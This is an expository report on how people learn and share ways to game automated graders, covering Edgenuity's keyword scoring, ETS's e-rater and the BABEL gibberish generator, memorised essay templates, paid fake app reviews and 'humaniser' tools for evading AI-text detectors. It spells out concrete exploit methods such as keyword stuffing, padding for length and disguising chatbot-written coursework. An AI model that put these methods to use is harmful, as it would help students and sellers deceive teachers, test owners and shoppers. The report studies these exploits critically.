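# How knowledge of exploiting automated graders spreads among people

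## What it means to exploit an automated grader

An automated grader is software that scores, ranks or filters people's work or products with little or no human judgement in each case. Search engines use graders to rank web pages, and app stores use them to decide which apps shoppers find first. Schools and testing companies use them to mark essays and short answers, and employers use them to sort job applications before anyone reads them. A good score can be worth money, a university place or an interview, so the people being graded have a strong reason to find out what raises it. Some of what they learn improves the work, but some raises only the score, and people share that knowledge too, with friends, in forums and in courses they sell.

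In this report, the target is the quality that the grader's owner wants to measure, such as writing ability or the usefulness of a web page. An operator is a person or firm whose work the software grades, or someone who acts for them, such as a tutor or a marketing agency. An exploit is a way to raise the score without a matching gain in the target.

Exploits are possible because graders don't measure their targets directly. In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the target the "key characteristic" and point out that a decision-maker can only estimate it from proxies, meaning observable features that have gone along with it in the past. A lender, for example, can't observe whether someone will repay, so it has to rely on other information. Even for drunk driving, courts rely on the alcohol in a driver's breath or blood, which is a very close proxy for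 impairment but still a proxy. The only way to allocate something scarce without proxies is to use a lottery or a queue. Human judges use proxies too, though Bambauer and Zarsky expect them to be less rigid about it than a program. That rigidity affects how knowledge spreads, because a trick that worked on a program once will probably work again for other people.

### The Edgenuity case

A clear example comes from Edgenuity, an American platform for online school courses, in September 2020, when the pandemic had moved much of US schooling online. *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade* (Low, 2020) reposts the fullest account, which Monica Chin wrote for the news site The Verge. Dana Simmons, a history professor in California, found her twelve-year-old son in tears because he had scored 50 out of 100 on his first history assignment. The mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted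 his answers, so no teacher could have read them. Simmons watched him do more assignments, looked at the correct answers that the platform showed at the end, and guessed that the software was scanning for particular words. Her son then began answering each short-answer question with two long sentences and a string of separate keywords, and he started getting 100 on every assignment. For a question about the advantage that Constantinople's location gave the Byzantine empire, he added "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India", "China" and "Middle East".

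The guess was right. Edgenuity had published the rule on its own website, which The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quoted. In activities that used keywords to set the score, an answer earned 0% if it contained none of them and 100% if it contained at least one. Other questions gave partial credit according to the number of keywords.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a pupil needs only one keyword for full credit. If only keywords count, wrong words and bad grammar don't lower the score, so adding words can only help. Two pupils at other high schools had noticed that they could paste the question into the answer box instead of thinking of words themselves, since a question about Constantinople probably contains some of the words that belong in the answer. One of them told Chin that this earned full credit "pretty much every time." Partial-credit questions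 require more keywords, so a longer list helps. Another pupil said he could find the exact keywords or sample answers online nine times out of ten. He worked only three keywords into each answer because he believed a good cheater doesn't aim for a perfect score.

An automated grader's score can differ from the understanding it is meant to measure. Suppose the keyword list for the Constantinople question contains "trade" and "ship", and three pupils answer it. The first properly explains how the city's position brought it trade, the second types only "ship", and the third gives an equally good explanation in words that aren't on the list. The first two get 100 and the third gets 0. (A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) raised the case of a pupil who knows the subject well but picks the wrong synonyms.) So the mark was a poor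 guide to understanding before anyone exploited it. Once every pupil pastes a list, they all get 100, and the mark no longer indicates who understands the subject. Simmons wrote that her son had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". That may be slightly unfair to him, because he usually found the keywords in the assigned article or video, but his understanding still improved far less than his grade.

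Chin gives good evidence of how the trick worked but little evidence of how common it was. The company says more than 20,000 schools used the platform, but Chin spoke to eight students, and a developer familiar with Edgenuity said short answers made up less than 5% of the course content.

Teachers could review any answer and override the mark, but most of the students, and Simmons, said they had never seen a teacher do it. "Little or no human judgement in each case" therefore has to describe what people do, not what the software allows. A case study by Imagine Learning (2025), which now sells Edgenuity, describes a different arrangement on its newer platform, EdgeEX, where software suggests comments and the teacher chooses among them. By spring 2025, 58% of the feedback on short writing there drew on AI. Such a tool becomes an automated grader only if the teacher clicks through the suggestions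 without reading the pupil's answer.

Pasting keywords into Edgenuity was an exploit because it raised marks without improving the grasp of Byzantine history that the marks were meant to measure. This is true whether or not anyone broke a rule, and calling it an exploit is not a judgment of the pupil. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) defines gaming the system as a strategic attempt to secure a better outcome than the system's design intended. Edgenuity is an awkward case under that definition, because the software did exactly what its owner had announced. A definition based on what the marks are meant to measure avoids this difficulty.

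### Three kinds of exploit

Pasting keywords exploits the scoring rule, and tests that people design and mark can be exploited too. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes a preparation book for the Massachusetts state tests that told students to memorise common Pythagorean triples, the whole-number ratios such as 3:4:5 that fit the sides of a right-angled triangle. A student who has memorised them can fill in a missing side without knowing how to use the theorem, as long as the test's writers tend to choose whole-number sides.

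Other operators learn the questions in advance instead of manipulating the scoring rule. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with strong vocabularies and tests each applicant on 40 words, a sample of the huge number that a young adult knows. Somebody then teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test. The words were well chosen and the applicants' answers are correct, but the publisher learns nothing about who has the larger vocabulary, because scores on those 40 words no longer reflect how many other words each applicant knows.

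Real question banks can be about as exposed as the publisher's 40 words. In *Failing to Learn from Failure*, Darling-Aduana, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) pasted into a search engine all 1,408 test questions from an online Algebra 1 course that American pupils commonly take to make up a failed credit. They found answers to 90.5% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were correct. Some had been online since 2015. The course also reused questions when pupils retook its five-question mastery tests. In nearly two-thirds of the 200 assessments that one instructor tracked, two or three of the five questions came back, although the banks held enough for at least one entirely new test. Leaked questions from the GRE, the American graduate-admissions test, are a similar case.

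The remaining kind of exploit corrupts the grader's inputs. A search engine may treat links from other sites as a sign that a page is worth reading, and a shop may rank its products partly by their reviews. An operator who buys links or posts fake reviews feeds the grader false evidence, and doesn't need to find a flaw in the scoring or see any questions in advance. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can rarely falsify a grader's data directly, and that in most settings they can only change the behaviour that the data record. That seems right for credit scores or tax audits, but it fits less well where the grader gathers its evidence from the open web, since anyone can write a review.

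These kinds of knowledge also differ in how widely they can be reused. A pupil who understands the keyword rule can use it on every keyword question in every course. A leaked answer works for only one question, and only while that question stays in the question bank. A bought link raises the ranking of only the page it points to.

### Preparation, optimisation and cheating

Many ways of trying to raise a score are honest. Koretz sorts test preparation into seven types. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively produce real learning, up to a point, while cheating is bad. The other three can be good or bad. Reallocation moves classroom time towards what the test covers. Alignment fits teaching to the official standards that the test follows, and Koretz regards it as reallocation. Coaching focuses on small details of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice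 question.

His later paper gives a more exact way of putting this. Treat a test as a bundle of performance elements, which are all the things about a test that affect how people do on it. Each element has a test weight, which is how strongly the score responds to it, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. In symbols, with p for performance on an element, w for its test weight and v for its inference weight:

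score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

target = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …

Honest preparation raises p on elements where the inference weight, v, is large, while exploits raise it where the test weight, w, is large and v is small. In Edgenuity's all-or-nothing questions, the presence of a keyword carried all of the test weight and almost none of the inference weight. Reallocation is harder to judge because the pupil does learn the topics that count most on the test, and the harm depends on what the teacher dropped to make room for them.

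Researchers cannot observe the inference weights directly, so they check whether a gain also appears on other tests. They compare the trend on a high-stakes test with the trend on an audit test that covers similar material but puts less pressure on schools, often the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States. If scores rise on the high-stakes test and barely change on the audit test, much of the rise is probably inflation, though some of the difference can come from how closely each test fits the curriculum.

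Koretz sets cheating aside because it can arise almost regardless of how people build the test. That is a good way to distinguish it from an exploit, which depends on a particular feature of the grader. Imagine Learning (2024) warned schools about scripts that play the course videos, answer the questions and generate essays on a pupil's behalf, and it gives a zero when it detects one. A script's work could also deceive an attentive human teacher, but a list of loose keywords would not. The categories overlap, since a pupil who looks up answers during a test is cheating and also relying on the vendor to reuse its questions.

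Learning essay structure is mostly honest preparation. If a test is meant to measure writing ability, putting a claim first and supporting it is part of what it should measure, and any competent reader should notice the improvement. Koretz also allows that a little coaching in an unfamiliar format can make scores more accurate, because it removes an obstacle unrelated to the subject. Memorising a template with gaps to fill in is different, because most of the prose would be the same whatever the question.

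Rewriting a page title is harder to classify. Suppose a useful guide to mending bicycle brakes is titled "Notes, part 4". Its author changes the title to "How to mend bicycle brakes", and the page rises in the rankings. This shouldn't count as an exploit, although it would on a literal reading of the definition, because the guide itself is no better than before. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish harmful gaming from strategic behaviour that makes a person more deserving or corrects a grader's mistake. The new title corrected a mistake, since the old ranking was too low for the page's quality. A "matching gain" therefore has to include cases where the score catches up with existing quality, and most permitted optimisation is of this kind. Putting the same title on a page that only sells bicycles would be an exploit. Many titles fall between these two cases because they promise slightly more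 than the page delivers. For those, the search engine's owner in effect decides what is acceptable, and can change its mind.

Copying a job advert's wording into a CV is the hardest of these cases to classify. An applicant who has managed budgets for ten years and called it "finance work" can honestly switch to the advert's "budget management", and the change gives the employer a more accurate picture. Someone who once sat in on a budget meeting can make the same edit. For that applicant, the edit is an exploit if the phrase is barely true, and plain cheating if it is a lie, which would mislead a human recruiter too. Software that reads only the CV can't distinguish these cases, because the wording is the same and only the applicants' experience differs.

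### Two laws and two quantities

Social scientists have two well-known rules for what happens when people aim at a score. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more weight a number carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* explains that in schools, the people held accountable for scores behave in unwanted ways and the scores become inflated. Koretz quotes the test designer E. F. Lindquist, who warned in 1951, before either law was named, that widespread and continued use of a test would by itself weaken the correlation between its scores and what its users cared about.

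None of these statements includes a rate. The expected damage from an exploit also depends on how many people know about it and how long it keeps working. An exploit does little harm if only three people know about it or if it stops working within a week.

Spread speed is how quickly the share of operators using an exploit grows after its first use. Measuring it requires a count of the users and a count of everyone who could have been one, and the interviews about Edgenuity provide neither. A rising share can include both people who learned the exploit from others and people who discovered it independently. Simmons, for example, worked the trick out herself and then posted it on Twitter, where other pupils could learn it.

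A half-life is the time it takes for half of something to disappear, so each use of the term needs to specify what is being measured. It can be the exploit's placements, which are individual uses of it, such as fake reviews or spam pages, or its effect, which is the extra score it brings. These two half-lives can differ widely. If a shop's owner stops counting fake reviews towards the ranking but doesn't delete them, the placements remain indefinitely while their effect on the ranking ends at once. If the owner deletes half the fake reviews of a product that has thousands, its average rating may hardly change.

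## How a trick becomes something that can be taught

An exploit passes easily from its finder to a stranger when it can be written down, works on many questions, takes little skill, and gives a result the learner can check. The Edgenuity trick met all four conditions. Dana Simmons could explain it on Twitter in a sentence or two, it worked on every keyword question, a twelve-year-old could carry it out, and the mark came back in under a second, so doubtful pupils could test it themselves. Essay scoring is a good place to test these conditions because researchers have been trying to mislead essay graders, and publishing the results, since at least 2001.

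### How an essay becomes a number

Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay grader in the 1960s, looked for proxies that a computer could count, such as the share of uncommon words as a proxy for apt word choice. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a later program that uses such proxies. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, has used its e-rater program since 1999. The second version reduces each essay to ten numbers. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. "Organization" compares the parts that the program detects, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, with a standard five-paragraph essay, and "development" is the average length of those parts. Another two measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that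 of human-marked essays on the same question.

The program puts each number on a common scale and adds them up. With x for a feature's value, m and s for its mean and standard deviation in a set of sample essays, and w for its weight:

z = (x − m) / s

score = a + b(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The constants a and b shift and stretch the result so that its average and spread match a human rater's. Koretz described tests in general as the same kind of weighted sum, but here the researchers published the weights. Organization and development had the largest weights. The two features that depend on the question had only 15% of the weight on average.

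In a sum like this, a high value on one feature can always make up for a low value on another. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters appeared to follow conditional rules instead. For example, a rater might refuse a high mark to any essay that ignores the question, however good its vocabulary.

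Length also affects the score, although Attali and Burstein tried to exclude it. To avoid zeros, the program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so a flawless 250-word essay gets an error rate of 1/250, while a flawless 500-word essay gets a better rate of 1/500. Attali and Burstein also point out that a grader that only counted words would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They offer this as a warning that agreement doesn't prove validity, but it also helps anyone looking for an exploit.

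Whether a trick works on many questions depends partly on whether they share a scoring model. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, compared a separate model for each of 252 GRE questions with a single model for each type of question, which ignored content. On issue questions, which ask for an opinion, the single model's scores had a correlation of .79 with a human rater's, compared with .80 for the separate models and .74 for a second human. ETS adopted the single-model approach for e-rater, its automated essay grader, on the GRE because it was cheaper and more consistent. It also meant that anything that raised e-rater's score on one issue question would probably raise it on all the others.

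### Attempts to mislead the grader

ETS had by then tested whether a description of e-rater would enable people to mislead it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts about the first version's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for. Each writer received two questions and tried to write two essays for each, one that e-rater would score too high and one too low. Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, and they wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers who didn't know what the writers were attempting scored every essay on the GRE's six-point scale.

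E-rater gave a higher score than the readers did to 26 of the 30 essays that their writers expected it to overrate. Six of those scores were only half a point too high, which ordinary disagreement could produce. The other 20 were at least a point too high, including three that were too high by three points or more. Getting e-rater to underrate an essay was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked. Across all the essays, the two readers' scores correlated at .82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at .42 and .37 with theirs.

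So a written description was enough, at least for experts. The trick that produced the largest gaps, repeating the same paragraphs several times, needed no expertise. FairTest, an American group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, reported in *Testing Computerized Writing Exams* that a Virginia schoolboy got the top score from an ETS grader with an essay that opened by repeating one sentence about wanting to see if the program worked. Repetition met every condition for a trick that can be taught, but it was also easy to detect. Powers and colleagues note that later versions of e-rater flag such essays and send them straight to human raters.

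Inviting experts to find weaknesses is slow, and the results depend on who takes part. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argued that testing programmes should measure the risk before they put a grader into use, and proposed a general framework for this. An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes the basic procedure, which is to score a set of responses, alter each one as a candidate might, and see how the scores change. Comparing each response with its altered version isolates the effect of the trick. Higgins and Heilman tried their framework on open-source engines that score short answers. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), who extended the work in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, report that those engines were vulnerable to answers that repeated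 themselves or added academic-sounding words.

Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 bad answers to ten questions and counted how many scored above zero. A conventional machine-learning grader rejected about 77%, while a neural network rejected only 53%. Up to 60% of the answers made by shuffling a correct answer's words earned some credit. The string in the paper's title earned full marks on a chemistry question because it contained pairs of letters, such as "kg", that also occur in good answers.

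These are serious faults in a grader, but teaching pupils to exploit them would be of little use. The random string worked because of the training answers for one question, and the researchers could explain it only by looking inside the model. A pupil would need to know the correct answer before shuffling it. Such measurements show how far a score can move, but not whether a candidate could move it in an exam.

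### BABEL and ETS's defence

The best-known attack on e-rater raises the same difficulty. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT, describes how he and three undergraduates built a program in 2014 that generates essays of fluent gibberish. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program writes the essay. The team met once a week and finished in four weeks. The essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access.

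To test e-rater, the team paid to use Score It Now, a website where ETS sold practice versions of the GRE's two essay tasks. Perelman generated 19 pairs of essays, most lengthened by mixing the paragraphs of two texts on the same keywords. Of the 38 essays, 16 got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. The sample is small and Perelman is a committed opponent of automated scoring, but even one top score for a meaningless essay would be hard to explain away.

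The practice site Score It Now also let learners check what they had been taught. The test-preparation firm PowerScore listed e-rater's features on its blog and recommended the site to its readers. Most of them presumably wanted to write better, but someone testing a trick could get a score from the site too.

ETS responded in 2018, when its researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor published a detector for essays written by the BABEL generator. Perelman replied that the detector was unnecessary because candidates can't run the generator in an exam. He also noted from the researchers' data that the new e-rater still gave the flagged essays middling to high scores, including 5s for about three-quarters of the 20,000 essays in one set. E-rater normally withholds the score of a flagged essay, however, which weakens this criticism. His stronger objection is that candidates can learn the generator's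 methods, chiefly writing at length and memorising rare words, and that the detector almost certainly wouldn't flag their essays.

Perelman cites no experiment that taught candidates those methods and measured the gain. The nearest evidence is a 2014 ETS study in which Bejar and colleagues replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones and found that scores rose only modestly. Perelman thinks 5% was too few. He may be right, but rare words alone don't look like a very effective exploit.

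ETS has never denied that nonsense can fool e-rater. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) conceded this in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, but replied that critics were imagining a system with no human reader. They added that a student who uses e-rater for practice has little to gain by fooling it. A broader defence is that real candidates write in good faith and don't submit nonsense. That is probably true of gibberish, because a candidate who expects a human reader would be foolish to submit it.

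How well the human reader protects the score depends on how the human and e-rater scores are combined. When the GRE first used e-rater in this way, the human's score stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise a second person read the essay and only the human scores counted, so fooling the program could gain a candidate nothing except another reading. By 2020, Perelman reports, ETS stated on its website that it averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed. A candidate then keeps half of any inflation in the e-rater score that is too small to trigger a second reading. The limit was looser still on the TOEFL, ETS's English test for people who speak other languages. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-advice blog TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS researchers as saying that a further reading there required a gap of 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 5.

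A candidate in that position can submit a dull, well-formed and vaguely relevant essay, provided the human reader marks it down only a little. The candidate doesn't need to write one that only a machine would accept.

### Anatomy of a template

A large pool of questions makes it impractical to memorise a good essay for each one, which would be the obvious way to prepare. At 400 words each, essays for all 252 GRE questions would total about 100,000 words. Candidates seem reluctant to do even much lighter work. In a study described in the GRE research compendium edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), people received 27, 54 or 108 essay questions before the real test. Most spent less than an hour practising, however many questions they received.

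A template avoids the problem because the candidate memorises one text and changes only the words in the gaps. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) found one online while studying answers to the Pearson Test of English, a rival to the TOEFL, and reproduce it in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. The template has roughly 225 fixed words and four gaps. It presents a belief as a growing trend, takes a position, lists benefits general enough to fit almost any topic, and concludes that they are too great to ignore. A candidate who puts three words in each gap writes about 5% of the finished essay.

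The ten features of e-rater, a different grader from Pearson's, show why such a text might score well. The fixed words determine the organization, most of the length, the rarity of the vocabulary and nearly all of the grammar before the candidate has seen the question. Only the measures of question-specific vocabulary depend much on what the candidate puts in the gaps, and those had 15% of the weight in e-rater's second version and none in the GRE's single model. The template that Samant and colleagues found contains a couple of grammatical errors, which everyone who learns it will copy, but a few errors in 225 words lower the score only slightly.

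Templates are unusually easy to teach. A template is a piece of writing, so people can pass it on without losing anything, and the learner doesn't have to understand why it works. The learner mostly has to memorise it and know enough grammar to fit a noun or a clause into each gap. Human readers are also surprisingly slow to notice templates. Samant and colleagues found that raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw it, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays.

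But a template covers only one type of question. One that lists benefits suits a question about whether something is a good idea but is little use for comparing two sources. ETS tried to exploit this limit when it revised the GRE. It attached different instructions to the same passage, so that one candidate had to examine an argument's unstated assumptions and another had to say what evidence would test it. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani checked the new questions on 17,356 responses and found that e-rater agreed with human raters about as well as before. The responses came from an unscored extra section, where nobody had a reason to recite a memorised text, so the trial couldn't show whether the new instructions discouraged templates. A human reader still has to catch essays that answer the wrong instruction, because a scoring model that ignores content can't detect them.

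### Do coached essays explain the gaps between countries?

If many candidates recite memorised text, e-rater should score their essays higher than human raters do. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found such a gap on the GRE in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012). The two averages were close for most groups, but on the issue task, essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The gap was much smaller elsewhere in Asia, including Taiwan. Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were encouraging candidates to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text.

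Several details support them. E-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the", which Perelman suggests may help to explain Mandarin speakers' high scores, but this should inflate scores in Taiwan too. The gap was also smaller on the argument task, where candidates must analyse a particular passage and generic text is harder to fit in. Expert raters who later reviewed essays for ETS found that "shell text", or reusable filler, was prevalent in those from China, according to a report that TOEFL Resources quotes in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*.

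Other evidence suggests that coaching is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2011) examined newer GRE data and found that e-rater again scored issue essays from mainland China higher than human raters did, by an average of 0.45 points across 4,005 essays. For Japan, Korea and Taiwan the difference was 0.03 or less. The Chinese essays were longer than average and scored higher for organization and vocabulary, which is consistent with memorised text, but they also contained more language errors, which memorisation explains less well. After experts re-marked the essays with the largest discrepancies, Ramineni and colleagues concluded that e-rater penalised errors too lightly, overvalued length and sometimes undervalued content. A candidate who had learned to write a lot would benefit from all of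 these flaws without memorising anything.

The contrast with Taiwan is also less clear on the TOEFL than on the GRE. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for candidates from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as mainland China. Coaching could explain that too, but it would then not be limited to the mainland. E-rater's scores can also differ from human raters' scores without coaching. It scored the argument essays of African American candidates slightly lower than human raters did, and Perelman suggests that it penalises verb forms that differ from standard English.

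If memorised text raised e-rater's score by 1.5 points relative to a human's, 30% of the candidates from mainland China would have had to use it to produce an average gap of 0.45. If it raised the score by half a point, 90% would have had to use it. Neither is impossible, but nobody in these studies recorded which candidates had taken a course or what it had taught them. Coaching probably accounts for a good part of the mainland gap on the GRE, but how much can't be determined from the published averages.

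### Exploits that teach badly

Some of the tricks in the Powers study would be difficult to teach. Several writers got high scores for essays that rambled or reasoned badly but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The method is easy to describe, but using it in a timed exam takes a fluent writer, who needs it least. The skill is tacit, meaning that the writer can use it without being able to break it into steps for somebody else. A weak candidate who tries to copy it will ramble without producing the complex sentences. Templates appeal partly because a fluent writer has already written those sentences.

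Other exploits depend on access that a lesson can't supply. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's compendium, coaching schools can collect live essay topics, which candidates elsewhere may never see. The value is in the list, which a person can't get just by hearing how the school collected it.

Lack of access can also prevent people from checking whether an exploit works. In 2012 Mike Winerip, a reporter for The New York Times, asked Pearson to let Perelman try its essay engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor. A Pearson vice president refused because Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work. Two years later the BABEL team still had no access to the engine, so their results don't cover it. A coach without access could still sell advice about it, but a pupil would have to sit the real test to try that advice. Even then, one score wouldn't show whether the trick worked, because the pupil couldn't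 know what the same essay would have earned without it.

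## Who sells the knowledge, and in what form

The exploit market is the paid and unpaid trade in help with raising scores, and it includes even a coach's untested advice. The help comes as free tips, paid lessons, tools, and services that do the work for the customer. The important difference between these forms is how much the customer still has to know.

People who post free tips earn money from their audience through advertising, commissions or a course. The viewer has to understand the tip, judge whether it's any good and carry it out alone. A paid lesson adds practice and someone to ask, but the pupil, like the buyer of a template, still has to perform in the exam room. A software tool carries out the exploit itself, so its user needs to know only that the grader exists and how to use the tool. Someone who hires a service has to know what to ask for, what it costs and whom to pay.

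A service can quickly spread the use of an exploit while the number of people who know the method hardly changes. Pupils who learn to paste keywords into an answer box can each teach the trick to others. App developers who buy fake reviews from the same firm have also used an exploit, but if the firm closes, most of them can't carry on without finding another one.

### Search rankings and language tests

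Knowledge of search optimisation, the work of getting web pages to rank higher, comes in all four forms. Site owners and consultants swap tips on forums and blogs, where a useful answer also advertises its author. Consultants sell courses, software firms sell programs that suggest which words a page lacks, and agencies do the whole job. Much of this is honest, such as giving the bicycle-repair guide a better title, but selling links is not. Google's spam policies forbid paid links unless they carry a tag marking them as links the search engine should not count.

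Someone can buy a link without knowing how a search engine weighs links. It would help to know whether links from the seller's sites still affect rankings, but that is much harder to check than whether the link was placed, because the link's effect is mixed up with everything else that changed that month.

Search optimisation can also attract customers for exploits of other graders. A blog site of Bryn Mawr College (2026), an American liberal-arts college, carried a promotional list of the five best essay rewriters, dated 31 August 2026. The list ranked a product called Clever AI Humanizer first and mentioned fewer AI-detection flags among the benefits of such software. Its author is unknown and may have been a student who liked the product, but marketers do try to place pages like this on college and newspaper sites, because a well-regarded domain can help a page rank higher in search results.

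Schools that coach candidates for language tests mainly sell lessons, and free tips help advertise them. PowerScore, whose blog listed e-rater's features, also sells preparation courses. An influencer can similarly give away a few stock phrases in a video and charge for the full set. A school with several hundred pupils has an advantage over a lone candidate because it could compare the scores of pupils who used a template with those of pupils who didn't.

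The exam room limits what sellers can offer beyond lessons. Candidates usually sit the test under supervision, without the seller or any software, so they have to learn the techniques beforehand. Paying someone else to sit the test would avoid this, but that is cheating. App stores and homework have no exam room, so people there rely much more on tools and services.

### The app-promotion trade

The most detailed evidence on services comes from Google Play, Google's app store, which ranks apps in search results partly by their installs, ratings and reviews. For *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* (2019), Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues questioned people who sell fake installs, ratings and reviews. They found 560 such sellers in Facebook groups and on freelancing sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and wrote to all of them. Of the 72 who replied, 25 controlled at least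 100 accounts, had worked in the trade for at least a year and had done at least 100 jobs. Eighteen of these agreed to an interview. All were men aged 19 to 29, and most had a university degree. Thirteen lived in Bangladesh, four in India and one in New Zealand. On average, they had spent three years in the trade and had worked on 34 apps in the past month.

People who sell fake reviews have a motive to exaggerate what they can do, so Rahman and colleagues also collected data from 39 other workers, who revealed 1,164 Google Play accounts they controlled. These accounts had posted 21,767 fake reviews of 6,362 apps. One worker had reviewed 927 apps from just 42 accounts. This confirms that such workers post on a large scale, but it doesn't confirm what the 18 interviewees claimed about their own businesses, because none of them were among the 39 workers.

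Five of the 18 participants said they worked alone, although four of them could call on between 200 and 1,000 real users to post reviews. The other 13 belonged to teams of at least ten. Some teams had offices, and others existed only online. One man ran a phone repair shop and posted reviews from phones that customers had left with him. Fifteen participants described a hierarchy. Job managers dealt with the app developers, admins handed out tasks and checked the results, and other workers created new accounts. One participant's team had 10 to 12 admins, each in charge of 15 to 20 people. Another participant insisted that his team had no hierarchy.

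Some teams ran fake accounts themselves, and one participant said his team of 13 controlled 80,000 of them. Others recruited what Rahman and colleagues call organic workers, who are real people posting from their own accounts and phones. The largest operation of this kind was a company with about 150 staff directing 15,000 reviewers through WhatsApp and Facebook groups, according to one participant, who is the only source for these figures.

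Two participants said they paid their reviewers a flat $0.40 per review. In other teams, the members shared the earnings. Three participants said the job manager took 10–25% and the team leader 10–50%, and the reviewers split the rest equally. Customers paid $0.50 to $6 per review, with an average of $2.16. At the average price and the flat rate, a developer who orders 100 reviews pays $216, of which the reviewers get $40. The two figures come from different sets of participants, so the difference isn't any particular firm's margin, but most of the money probably goes to the people who find the customers and organise the work.

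Admins have most of the knowledge. An organic reviewer receives a link to the app and a few instructions, and doesn't need to know the reasons for them. An admin sees far more, because reviewers send in screenshots as proof of their work. All 18 participants said that Google had deleted some of their reviews. Most put the share below 5%, while four said 10–20%. An admin can look for something the deleted reviews have in common and change the instructions, which someone who has posted only two reviews can't do. However, the admins disagreed about why reviews were deleted, and one participant said that Google sometimes deleted genuine reviews and left fake ones it should have caught.

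Some developers knew more than others. Sixteen participants had seen jobs in which the customer specified how many reviews to post each day, so some customers had picked up ideas about how Google detects fraud. Others had plenty of money and wanted a certain number of reviews, whether or not the reviews lasted.

For a later study of the trade, *RacketStore* (2021), Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues built an Android app that recorded, with the owner's consent, which apps and accounts were on a phone and how the owner used them. They installed it on 803 devices, 580 controlled by app-promotion workers and 223 by ordinary users. They recruited the workers from 16 Facebook groups with 86,718 members in total, though some people presumably belonged to several groups and many may never have posted a review. Five of the groups were closed, but all five let the researchers in.

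The workers' devices had 10,310 Gmail accounts, or about 18 per device. Google Play was still displaying 217,041 reviews from those accounts when Hernandez and colleagues wrote their paper. About 69% of the devices also showed signs of everyday personal use, while the rest seemed to serve only for promotion. This makes the claims about thousands of part-time reviewers more believable. Most of these people had a small sideline using a phone and a few extra accounts, rather than a phone farm.

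There is less public evidence since then. Apple publishes yearly totals of the fraudulent ratings and reviews it removes from its store, but these totals don't show how many fakes remained or what anyone paid for them. The prices that Rahman and colleagues collected date from 2018. Prices may have fallen since, because language models have made it almost free to write a review, but the text was probably never the expensive part. An account that passes for a real customer's is harder to produce, and Amazon sellers who want fake reviews recruit real customers through similar groups.

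### Tools that disguise AI-written coursework

An AI-text detector is also an automated grader. It scores an essay on how likely it is that software wrote it, and the score is meant to reflect who actually did. Handing in a chatbot's essay is cheating, but disguising it to get a better score from the detector is an exploit, and a busy trade in tools for doing this has grown up since 2023. Humanisers are programs that rewrite AI-generated text so that it no longer resembles a chatbot's. Autotypers slowly type a finished text into a document, adding fake errors and corrections, because many teachers now check the version history.

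Much of the free advice is on video sites. In July 2024, Foltýnek and Newton (2025), in *What Does YouTube Advise Students About Bypassing AI-Text Detection Tools?*, searched YouTube and analysed the 82 most-viewed videos that they could transcribe, which had about 6.4 million views in total. The median video had 17,527 views, and the most popular had almost 780,000, about an eighth of the total. Not all the channels were about education; one with 367,000 subscribers covered digital marketing and time-saving software. Some videos explained what detectors measure, so viewers could learn to revise a text by hand, but many steered viewers towards a named tool. They also invited viewers to leave their own tips in the comments, which collects new advice and makes the channel more visible.

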